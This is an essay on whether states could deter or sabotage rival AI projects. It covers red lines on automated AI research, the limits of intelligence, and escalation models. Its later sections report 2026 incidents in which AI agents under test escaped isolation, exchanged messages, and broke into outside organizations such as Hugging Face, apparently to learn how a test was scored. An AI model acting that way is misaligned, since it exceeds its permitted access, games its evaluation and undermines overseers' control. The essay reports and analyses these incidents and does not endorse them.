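An attacker could cause a longer delay by stopping the production of new chips. Very few factories can make the most advanced ones, and the most important of these factories are in Taiwan. Destroying them could hold back AI development for years. But they supply most of the world, often including the attacker, and bombing them would be an attack on Taiwan as well as on the rival. It also wouldn't stop a project that already had enough chips.

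Researchers can compensate for some lost hardware with better methods. If the computing needed for a given level of performance keeps halving about every eight months, a developer that permanently lost half its chips could still train the planned model, about eight months late. But progress on methods would probably slow, because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

### Would a few months be enough?

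The nuclear cases mostly support MIRI's view that sabotage would delay a determined rival without stopping it. Syria is the exception, but it was much weaker and more dependent on outside help than the United States or China.

Supporters of sabotage can reply that a delay may be enough. In forecasting whether MAIM would work, Delaney required only a setback of at least six months. If the United States is about six months ahead of China, a setback that long could let China catch up. It could matter more during an intelligence recursion, when six months might equal years of ordinary research. The delay could also give governments time to negotiate and developers time to make their systems safer.

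The value of a delay depends on what the attacker fears. If the United States and China each delay the other by six months, neither gains on the other, so a government that fears falling behind is no better off. A government that fears losing control of AI gains six months in which nobody builds a dangerous system. This helps only if researchers can use the time, which would be harder if an attack destroyed their computers or drove their work into secret military laboratories.

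Attacks can also make the rival try harder, as Israel's raid on Osirak did. The American and Chinese governments currently leave much of AI development to companies. A missile strike would surely convince either government that AI was vital to its security, and that government might then give its best developer more money and chips than the developer would ever have had otherwise. Undetected sabotage avoids this problem, but sabotage mild enough to escape notice is unlikely to cause a long delay.

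The case for delaying a rival is strongest when one of its projects is close to a dangerous step and other governments already have a plan for the months they would gain. Without such a plan, the attacker would have to strike again when the rival recovered, and the rival would be better prepared.

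## Could a state know when to act?

A government can aim sabotage at a dangerous step only if it knows its rival is about to take one. Deterrence also requires the rival to know which step would bring an attack. MIRI thinks MAIM's main problem is that it lacks a clear and visible red line, a stated threshold that is meant to trigger a response when crossed.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

MIRI's April 2025 critique draws on general writing about deterrence, including Mazarr's, for a list of seven conditions:

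1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The rival believes that it can carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes that it is willing to.
6. The threatened cost is greater than what the rival could gain.
7. The rival pays enough attention to costs and benefits.

The last four depend largely on how much harm sabotage can do and how much a state would risk to do it. The first three concern the red line itself. MIRI illustrates its framework with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where all three are fairly easy to meet. China would need a large attack to seize the island by force, it would struggle to hide the preparations, and both governments know what an invasion is.

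### Fully automated AI research as a red line

Hendrycks suggests drawing the red line at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, which he expects other states to be able to detect and disrupt.

This line fails the first condition if a developer can get most of the benefit while people still do some of the work. A laboratory where AI did nearly everything, and a few employees chose between its proposals, might advance almost as fast as one with no people. Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026), a US nonprofit that tests AI models, replied in its review that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully.

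A rival could also approach the line in a series of small steps, none of which seems serious enough to justify a response. Strategists call this "salami slicing." In military disputes it is usually deliberate, but an AI developer could do it unintentionally by giving its models a little more of the work each month.

The second condition, monitoring, is difficult because AI abilities tend to improve together. A company that trains a model to write better software will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, such as finding security flaws, so a foreign government is unlikely to do better.

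Testing a model at the end of training doesn't show what it will be able to do later either, because developers can add abilities afterwards. They can train it further on particular skills, or connect it to software that lets it use tools, keep notes and divide a long task among many copies. An inspector might correctly find in March that a model can't do independent research, and by June better software might enable it to.

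The last step could be very short. In nuclear policy, "breakout" means moving quickly from permitted activity to a bomb, which requires enriching uranium. MIRI applies the word to AI, where a developer might only need to switch copies of a model from ordinary programming to designing their successors, using the same chips in the same building.

The third condition, communication, looks easier to meet. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish fully autonomous research from today's AI-assisted research, and Epoch AI has a scale that makes the distinction more precise. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

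A government could announce AL5 as its red line, and its rival would understand. But the rival could evade the line by keeping a few supervisors who approve everything without reading it, so that its laboratory was nominally at AL4 but effectively at AL5. A lower line, such as AL4 for half of all research, would be harder to evade but much harder for outsiders to measure.

### Using threats to obtain inspections

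Inspectors could see much more than spies, but MIRI considers it circular to rely on threats of sabotage to make a rival admit them. The rival can ignore threats from a state that cannot tell whether the rival has crossed the line, and it has no reason to admit inspectors who would make those threats more effective.

A state that cannot see inside a rival's laboratories could threaten targets it can see. It could threaten to attack ordinary data centres, or industries that have nothing to do with AI, unless the rival opens its laboratories to inspection. MIRI thinks this would be unprecedented and that governments would resist it as blackmail. It adds that inspections obtained this way would need very close scrutiny before anyone could trust them.

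The problem is not quite as circular as MIRI suggests, because a badly informed state can still be dangerous. A government with a harmless project might invite inspectors because it feared that a nervous rival would attack by mistake. But a government whose project was close to the threshold for an attack would have strong reason to keep inspectors out, so voluntary inspections would work best for the least worrying projects. Refusing inspection would be weak evidence of a dangerous project, since governments also refuse in order to protect ordinary military and commercial secrets.

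### Two ways to be wrong

In an article for AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes a government could make. It could attack a harmless project (a false positive). In Arnold's hypothetical example, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a nationwide cloud-computing service. A government could also miss a real breakthrough (a false negative). Here he imagines American spies failing to notice that a Chinese laboratory has adopted a powerful new model design.

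Arnold expects both mistakes because AI progress is hard to measure from outside and may come in bursts, too fast for spies to report and officials to check. The work is also spread over many places. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, several with more than one site.

A frightened government might make either mistake even without MAIM. But accurate evidence matters more under a policy of sabotaging dangerous projects, because officials have promised to act on what they find.

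### What outsiders can see

Analysts can use satellite photographs of a data centre's construction, power lines and cooling equipment to estimate its electricity use. But they can't tell from the photographs whether the chips are training a new model, answering customers' questions or running thousands of automated researchers, because the building would look much the same from above in each case.

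Counting chips gives a rough upper limit on how much computing a country can do, but it reveals little about how well developers use it, and smuggling makes the count less reliable. Arnold argues that governments should also watch for new algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data. His example is R1, the model that DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American companies spent on frontier models. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them.

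A spy inside a laboratory could learn about such methods, as well as plans and unreleased models. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China, because security at American laboratories is lax and China's government can watch its own citizens closely. A state that feared sabotage might also feed false information to foreign spies to make its projects look less advanced. Even an honest, well-placed spy would mostly repeat the opinions of the developer's staff, who may not know how close they are to full automation.

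A developer's public releases show only the minimum it can do. In 2026, one could argue from Anthropic's public models alone that its progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace. The commentator Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this argument fails once the company's unreleased models are included.

Combining these sources would help, because a new building, a large chip purchase and a recruit's account of what happens inside are better evidence together than separately. A government would still have to judge probabilities.

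### How many alarms would be true?

Even a fairly good warning sign produces mostly false alarms when the thing it warns of is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of the foreign projects a government suspects have crossed its red line, and that a warning sign, perhaps a sudden shift of chips from serving customers to research, appears in 80 per cent of those projects and in 10 per cent of the others.

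If 50 of 1,000 suspected projects have crossed the line, and the sign appears in 40 of them and in 95 of the 950 harmless ones, the government gets 135 alarms. Of these, 40 are true, or about 30 per cent. The government also misses ten real cases.

The table shows how the result changes with a better sign or a higher starting suspicion.

| Suspected projects that have crossed | Sign appears in those that have | Sign appears in those that have not | Alarms that are true |
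|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 95% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 80% | 2% | 68% |
| 20% | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| 20% | 80% | 2% | 91% |

Catching more of the real cases barely raises the share of flagged projects that are real, because nearly all the false alarms remain. Intelligence agencies would do better to look for signs that harmless projects rarely show. They could also wait for a second sign. If the second sign were independent and as reliable as the first, about 77 per cent of the projects that showed both would be real cases, but the government would miss 36 per cent of the real cases instead of 20 per cent. Signs are seldom independent, however. A company that builds a cloud service needs both a data centre and chips, so seeing the chips adds little once analysts have seen the data centre.

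How sure an official is after an alarm depends as much on their initial suspicion as on the alarm's reliability, and nobody knows how high that suspicion should be. An official who thinks half of all suspected projects have crossed the line will be 89 per cent sure after an alarm, while a colleague who thinks only 5 per cent have will be 30 per cent sure after the same alarm. Better satellites will not settle their disagreement unless they greatly reduce false alarms.

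A government might attack even if it knew the alarm was probably false. If sabotage would certainly stop the project and waiting would bring no better evidence, attacking on an alarm with a 30 per cent chance of being right makes sense for anyone who thinks a missed breakthrough is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a needless attack. Someone who believes that a rival's superintelligence would end their country's independence could easily think so, though the comparison depends on how far a mistaken attack would escalate. A government that considers AI more dangerous will therefore be willing to attack a larger number of harmless projects.

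### Can a vague red line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. They cite America's vague threats against cyberattackers and the courts' enforcement of laws that use words like "reasonable". But they reject "AGI" because they think the term means too little to influence a rival. They propose that governments start with an approximate line and clarify it through regular talks.

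This is a good answer to critics who demand an exact definition. A rival that isn't sure where the line is may stay well back from it. But a government may also be unsure of the facts, and a vague line doesn't help it decide when to act. If hackers shut down a country's power grid, its government knows at once that something terrible has happened, even if it hasn't decided how to respond. A court that applies the word "reasonable" hears evidence from both sides first. A government watching a foreign AI laboratory may have neither an obvious event nor a hearing to rely on.

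MIRI notes that some people think a recursion could finish before anyone could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which would give rivals plenty of time. They add that if the line proved too late, inspections could support an earlier one.

If a recursion took months, a government that knew when it had begun would have time to act. Suppose it takes eight months, spies need three to notice it, and officials need another two to confirm it and agree on a response. That leaves three months for sabotage. But if research is automated gradually, officials may disagree about whether the recursion has begun.

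### What the laboratories reported in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of how much of its own AI research is now done by AI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes several measures because outsiders cannot see what happens inside laboratories. According to Mint, Anthropic reported that the share of its research that its Claude models "lead", level AL4 on its scale, rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

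About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. That exceeds the number in Hendrycks's red line, so whether Anthropic has crossed it depends on whether the agents' work counts as "fully automated".

Another figure has risen gradually too. In an internal experiment that Anthropic reported in June, Claude matched a human researcher's judgement about what to do next 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI hopes that by March 2028 it will have an AI system that can do research.

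These figures call for caution because they come from the companies themselves. Anthropic worked out its index from internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged there is no standard method and that using AI to assess AI's work has risks. In its May review, METR found that Anthropic's earlier staff survey was too small and too loosely worded to show much about risk, and that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no".

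METR later got a closer look, spending about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Its best estimate was that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Zvi reports that METR would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. At the low end, Anthropic would make a year's worth of earlier progress in about nine months, and at the high end, in four. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, mainly by helping human researchers rather than by working alone.

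Few spies could hope for such access, and METR still had doubts. Its understanding of what might slow Anthropic down changed several times as it received more data. Employees who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual employees do, so the two results may be compatible, but a spy relying only on what staff said would have greatly overestimated the company's speedup.

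A foreign analyst who relied on published documents might have made the opposite mistake and underestimated how fast Anthropic's progress was accelerating. METR said that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The public version of METR's own findings, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. A government under inspection would probably make the same argument.

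Anthropic also has its own written threshold, which it meets when AI has plausibly made overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In early November the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluded from METR's public findings that it probably already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If a company and a well-informed outsider can disagree about whether the company has met its own threshold, two hostile governments will surely find it harder to agree.

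The 2026 figures do support one of Hendrycks and Khoja's points, that outsiders have had some warning. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent took six months, and one extrapolation Zvi quotes puts nearly full automation at around the end of 2027. But much of this warning came from a company that chose to publish it. If a foreign government threatened to sabotage any laboratory whose index passed a certain figure, laboratories would have a strong reason to stop publishing the index, or to keep enough people nominally in charge to stay below the limit.

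## How escalation would work

A state whose AI project is sabotaged might repair the damage quietly, hack something in return or go to war. States have usually reacted mildly to cyberattacks, but they have also started wars to stop a rival from overtaking them. The response to AI sabotage could follow either pattern.

### Why a rising state's promises may fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have divided peacefully. One of his answers was that a state that is growing stronger cannot commit itself to being generous later. Robert Powell developed this point in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Patell and Guest note in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that Powell showed a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides have complete information.

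Suppose two states have to divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. One of them is declining, with a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only 20 per cent next year. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the winner of a war this year takes both prizes. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.

This year, the rising state can offer at most the whole prize, worth 1. Next year it will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The best peaceful offer is therefore worth 1.1 in total, which is less than the declining state expects from attacking now, so it attacks.

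Both states would do better with a split of 1.35 for the declining state and 0.65 for the rising state than with war, which would leave the rising state with 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5. But the rising state would then have to hand over 0.35 next year, when 0.1 would be enough to keep the peace. The declining state can foresee this, so it has no reason to believe a promise of 0.35.

If the declining state expected a 50 per cent chance of winning next year, peace would be worth 1.4 and it would not attack. With the other numbers unchanged, it would attack only if it expected that chance to fall below 40 per cent. The table shows two more cases.

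| Chance of winning now | Chance next year | Value of war now | Value of the best peaceful offer | Does it attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 1.3 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 70% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.4 | No |
| 50% | 20% | 0.9 | 1.1 | No |
| 90% | 50% | 1.7 | 1.4 | Yes |

In the third row, a state that is only level with its rival today accepts the offer even though it expects to decline. But the offer has to be generous. If the rising state gave up half of this year's prize instead of all of it, peace would be worth 0.6 to the declining state, which would fight.

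The prospect of very large losses also prevents war. If the losses from fighting were 1 instead of 0.1, attacking in the first case would be worth only 0.4, while peace would still be worth at least 1. The losses from a nuclear war would far exceed any year's prize, so two nuclear powers should put up with a large shift before either attacks.

### What leaders would have to believe

Real governments have to guess how large the coming shift will be. Suppose the declining state in the first case thinks its chance of winning might either fall to 20 per cent or stay at 70. War is then the better choice only if the state considers the fall more than 60 per cent likely. Its decision therefore depends on what it believes about the rising state's project, even if those beliefs are wrong.

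Patell and Guest, who study how the United States could reassure its adversaries, list three things those adversaries may doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use that advantage to destroy their independence. If an adversary considers each of these 80 per cent likely, given the ones before, it puts the chance of all three at about 51 per cent, which in the example is too low for war. At 85 per cent each, the chance is about 61 per cent, and it attacks. Reassurance on any one of the three points could therefore prevent an attack, even if the adversary remained suspicious.

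Promises not to abuse an overwhelming advantage are unreliable. Patell and Guest point out that a country's behaviour while others can still resist it is weak evidence of how it would behave once they could not. An aggressive government could act with restraint until it had such an advantage. Even a sincere government might change its mind, or lose an election to people who never made the promise.

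In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this reasoning against those who want the United States to race. If superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states act rationally to survive, the race itself makes war between great powers more likely. An American official who tells Congress that the winner will dominate the world also gives Beijing a reason to stop the United States from winning.

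The Chinese government may doubt that today's language models will develop into superintelligence. According to Delaney, influential people in China seem more sceptical of this than their American counterparts. Their scepticism could change quickly if an AI system did something spectacular.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that fear of AI will lead to preventive war. One reason is that policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Another is that the likely targets have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the three authors think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly.

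Researchers at RAND also think war is unlikely. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists factors that affect the pressure for a preventive attack and applies them to AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

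This result differs from most discussion of MAIM, in which a desperate laggard attacks the leader, but the two-year example helps explain it. A state that already had AGI would be in the position of the fourth row, very strong now but expecting to lose its advantage. It would also know that the technology worked, while a state without it would be risking war over a forecast. The example is much simpler than Burdette and Demelash's analysis, so it illustrates their finding but doesn't confirm it. If they are right, the United States might be the likelier attacker, because many people expect it to reach AGI first.

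In his newsletter Import AI, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a dilemma in this research. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but it could also give them the beliefs that make an attack attractive. Keeping them ignorant would hardly be safer, since they might then find out suddenly, during a crisis. RAND's study *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* draws on past power shifts and nuclear proliferation, and concludes that uncertainty about AGI could push leaders to act because they cannot rule out disaster, or to hold back because they cannot tell how large or how near the danger is.

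### Why two governments might race when neither wants to

The two-year example assumes the shift in power. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the choices that produce it. In the model, two countries each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or speed up by putting less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one of them gets AGI first.

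The first country to reach AGI receives a benefit *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country also imposes a cost *c* on both, which covers accidents, misuse and conflict between great powers. Each country is better off accelerating, whatever the other does, when

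(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is a country's expected gain from a better chance of being first. If *A* is 10, *B* is 4 and *x* is 0.3, the left side is 1.2. The table shows the expected results for two levels of shared cost.

| What the countries do | Result if *c* = 1 | Result if *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep a normal pace | 7 each | 7 each |
| Both accelerate | 6 each | 5 each |
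| One accelerates | 7.2 for that country, 4.8 for the other | 6.2 for that country, 3.8 for the other |

When the cost is 1, each country accelerates and both end up with 6 instead of 7. When the cost is 2, neither gains by accelerating as long as the other holds back, so restraint can last. But if either expects the other to accelerate, it will accelerate too. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the countries would then need a way to check each other's behaviour as well as a shared fear of disaster.

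They also consider a version that lasts for many rounds, with AGI arriving at random. Countries also benefit from progress along the way, and restraint is easier to sustain when they gain more from it before AGI arrives than they would from accelerating. With a cost of 1 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, a country that has permanently chosen its pace needs to gain only about 0.02 more per round by holding back. With an 80 per cent chance, it needs to gain 0.8 more. In practice, a country that moves faster will often gain more, so even the smaller figure may be hard to reach.

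Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and dangers, though they acknowledge that real governments may not. In their model, the countries can only speed up their AI development, not attack each other, and war is included only as part of the shared cost. The model therefore explains why a race might begin but not how it might turn violent.

The simplest version of Philip Root's model for RAND ends in mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that upset the balance of power, and finds that each makes the competition less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes shared dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse or loss of control. Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result with a different model, which gives some support to the idea that fear of losing pushes states to compete while fear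 of accidents restrains them. But the researchers chose the payoffs in both models, so the results cannot show how likely a war is.

### What cyberattacks have led to so far

The evidence on actual cyberattacks is more reassuring. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Rivals mostly used them for spying, disruption and signalling, and none is known to have started a war.

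Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argue in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019) that it is hard to escalate by hacking. A state that wants to retaliate this way may not have access to a suitable target when it needs it. If it does, it can't be sure what the attack will achieve, and the damage is often modest. Using secret access may also end it, so officials may prefer to save it or keep using it for spying. A state could retaliate with bombs instead, but Borghard and Lonergan think this will seldom happen, because cyberattacks rarely do enough harm to justify it.

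In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off an airstrike and the United States reportedly disabled Iranian military computers instead. The cyberattack let him respond without killing anyone.

Public opinion seems to work in the same direction. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans to react to hypothetical attacks on the United States. They varied both the method of attack and its effects to see whether the method itself mattered to people. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack than against a conventional or nuclear one, even when they considered the harm comparable. The experiment measured what ordinary people would support, which may differ from what a president would do after a secret briefing.

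Crisis games come somewhat closer to official decisions. Schneider examined war games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016, and found that players were reluctant to launch cyberattacks early for fear of escalation. They were also reluctant to use force in response to cyberattacks against them. In a later project, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer put 580 players in charge of a fictional nuclear-armed state during a crisis. Some teams could hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own was vulnerable.

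The results suggest that confidence was more dangerous than fear. Teams with a working cyberweapon were tempted to use it against the enemy's nuclear forces, whereas vulnerable teams did not generally rush to launch first. A government with a reliable way into a rival's AI project might be tempted in the same way. Relying on the vulnerable teams' restraint would be risky, however, because players who lose a game don't suffer a real attack.

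Sabotage would probably have to continue for years to hold a rival back, and the historical record of 272 cases is also too small to show that such a long campaign would be safe. If a type of operation has happened 272 times without causing a war, the chance that any one of them causes a war could still be as high as about 1.1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a campaign of 50 similar operations would have a 42 per cent chance of causing a war. The true risk may be close to zero, and the 42 per cent figure assumes that operations are independent, which they are not really.

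### Why an AI project might be different

Most of those 272 operations did little lasting harm, and none threatened to decide which country would be more powerful ten years later. Borghard and Lonergan's argument depends on cyberattacks causing limited damage. If a government believed its AI project would determine its survival, it might consider losing six months of work worse than losing a warship.

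In a close AI race, both the saboteur and the victim would also find it harder to wait. A state can wait a year before responding to an ordinary hack, and often finds that it no longer needs to respond. In a close race, the victim might fear that waiting would leave it too weak to respond, and the saboteur would fear that waiting would give the victim time to recover.

A spoiled training run kills nobody and produces no pictures of burning buildings. The past record is probably a fair guide to minor sabotage, but it is a much poorer guide to destroying a large data centre or repeatedly crippling a project that the government has called vital. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, cautions that researchers had done little to test claims that AI makes accidental escalation more likely.

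Covert attacks can also make a later crisis more dangerous, even if they provoke no immediate response. Rendall and colleagues note that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised its systems. It would then overestimate its strength, while its rival, knowing about the sabotage, would refuse to back down. In a 1995 article, Fearon identifies such hidden information as another cause of war, because each side may expect to win.

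### Spying that looks like preparation for attack

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), Ben Buchanan explains how hacking for defensive reasons can frighten a rival. A government that wants to know what its enemies are planning has to break into their networks well in advance, because finding a way in can take months. A victim that cannot tell whether an intruder is a spy or a saboteur may break into the intruder's networks to find out, which frightens the other side in turn.

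Investigators sometimes infer an intruder's purpose from the target. In 2024 American agencies concluded that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon was preparing for sabotage, partly because the water and power systems it had entered held little worth stealing. This method would not work at a frontier AI developer, because a spy and a saboteur would both want access to the training systems.

A case in Taiwan shows how quickly an intrusion's purpose can become unclear. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a hacking tool that ran up to eight AI agents over four days in early July 2026. The agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, which looks like ordinary espionage. They then turned towards the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. An official who discovered them at that point could reasonably have feared something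 worse than spying. Taiwan's digital ministry reported no disruption and did not say who was responsible.

The victim of a cyberattack may not know what the attacker intends, even after the damage has begun. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a simulated Chinese cyber campaign against American ports. Even a three-day disruption could occupy senior officials as they tried to work out whether Beijing was sending a message, preparing for war or already starting one. If China launched a cyberattack on an American AI data centre during a dispute over Taiwan, American leaders might assume that it wanted to weaken them before an invasion, even if it only wanted to slow down a training run.

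### Accidents that look like attacks

Officials have suspected the wrong attacker before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been coaching them.

In 2026, AI companies' own systems became another possible source of such mistakes. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, which investigated separately, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They were supposed to be isolated from one another but had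 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Their apparent aim was to find out how the test was scored.

Other companies' agents have escaped from tests too. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had misconfigured some evaluations and that the first incident dated to April. A malicious software package that one model made ran on 15 outside systems. In September the Associated Press linked OpenAI's decision to pause training of its latest models to incidents in which its agents had probed US government websites.

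All these agents belonged to American companies, and the known victims did not include a foreign government's AI project. If agents from an American test had entered a Chinese developer's training cluster, Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders working from American servers with some of the best hacking tools in the world. They would have had little reason to guess that the agents were trying to improve a test score. OpenAI could not have truthfully explained the intrusion to them during the first week, because it had no explanation yet.

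Chinese officials might not accept the distinction between a company and its government. Patell and Guest cite research finding that after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo system beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military analysts consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. American officials often make the same assumption about Chinese companies.

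An honest explanation might not help much, because a government that had deliberately sabotaged a rival could also blame runaway agents. The best evidence of an accident would be the company's records, including its instructions to the agents and what they did in response. OpenAI gave METR some access to such evidence after the Hugging Face incident. Showing the same records to a hostile government would be much harder, because it could learn a great deal from them about the company's models. A channel between the two governments would at least let them talk while investigators worked.

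AI also makes deliberate attacks harder to trace. The Israeli company that analysed the intrusion in Taiwan could not determine which model the attackers had used. Lee argues that Chinese open models are especially useful to hackers because their developers do not report criminal use. Investigators may still identify the people behind an attack by tracing its servers and payments, but this is slow. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized websites belonging to a Chinese contractor group that had been hacking for the state since 2018.

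Uncertainty about who carried out an attack usually encourages caution. In crisis games described by The Republic of Agora (2025), it made players slower and more tentative. In the game about Russia, one private security company blamed the Russian government with high confidence, another blamed independent activists, and the National Security Agency had not yet decided. But the attack was severe enough that some players were willing to accuse Russia publicly and start retaliating without being certain.

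In four RAND exercises on a related problem, participants played the US president's senior national security advisers during a massive cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controlled. At first they struggled to work out who was behind it. RAND found that attribution was one of the most important things they needed to shape an international response. Officials who already expect an attack from a particular rival may feel sure too soon, which is more dangerous than being unsure, because a government that knows it is unsure can wait for more evidence.

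### Acting before the chance disappears

Access to a rival's network does not last. The owner may fix a flaw, replace a server or dismiss an employee, often without knowing that a spy was relying on it. If a hidden way into a rival's data centre has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each month, it has only about a 26 per cent chance of surviving six months.

A government that thinks it may need to stop the project in six months can attack now, before it knows whether the project is dangerous, or create several ways into the rival's systems to use later. If each had about a one in four chance of surviving until then, independently of the others, three would give the government about a 60 per cent chance of keeping at least one. But each additional intrusion increases the risk of detection, and a rival that found all three would probably assume that an attack was coming.

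The rival may feel the same pressure. If it believes its AI project is about to be sabotaged, it has reason to use whatever systems it already has, including military ones it has not tested properly. It might also attack the saboteur's hackers or their networks first.

The pressure becomes most dangerous when nuclear forces are involved. Brundage, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues add that weaker states might respond by automating their launch decisions. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as Dead Hand, so it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Such a system could protect a deterrent, but it would leave less time to discover that an alarm was false.

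### Retaliation against other targets

A victim of sabotage may retaliate against a different kind of target if its rival has nothing equivalent to hit, or if, as Mueller warned, retaliating in kind would hurt the rival too little.

Iran's response to Stuxnet followed this pattern. Iran could not damage an American uranium plant, but hackers linked to it disrupted the websites of dozens of American banks between 2011 and 2013, and in August 2012 others wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. American intelligence officials connected the bank attacks to Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. The retaliation was limited and came long after the sabotage, which supports the view that cyber conflicts escalate slowly. Its targets were companies, including one in a country that nobody has accused of creating Stuxnet. In 2026, during an open war, Iran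 went much further and struck Amazon's data centres with drones.

Nobody has agreed on what would be a proportionate response to the sabotage of an AI model. The victim might measure its loss by the money it had spent on training, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars, by the months it had lost, or by the military advantage it had expected from the finished system. A government that measured the loss in money could consider a cyberattack on a few banks proportionate, while one that thought it had lost its only chance of keeping up could justify a far more destructive response. The saboteur would probably choose the lowest estimate of the loss and regard any larger response as a new act of aggression.

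Taiwan makes this problem worse for the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to become a war. If China lost a major AI project to American sabotage, it could blockade Taiwan to cut off the United States and its allies from the island's chips. Washington would see the blockade as the start of a war over Taiwan, even if Beijing saw it as a measured reply to an attack on its technology.

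## How governments can support their own AI developers without inviting attack

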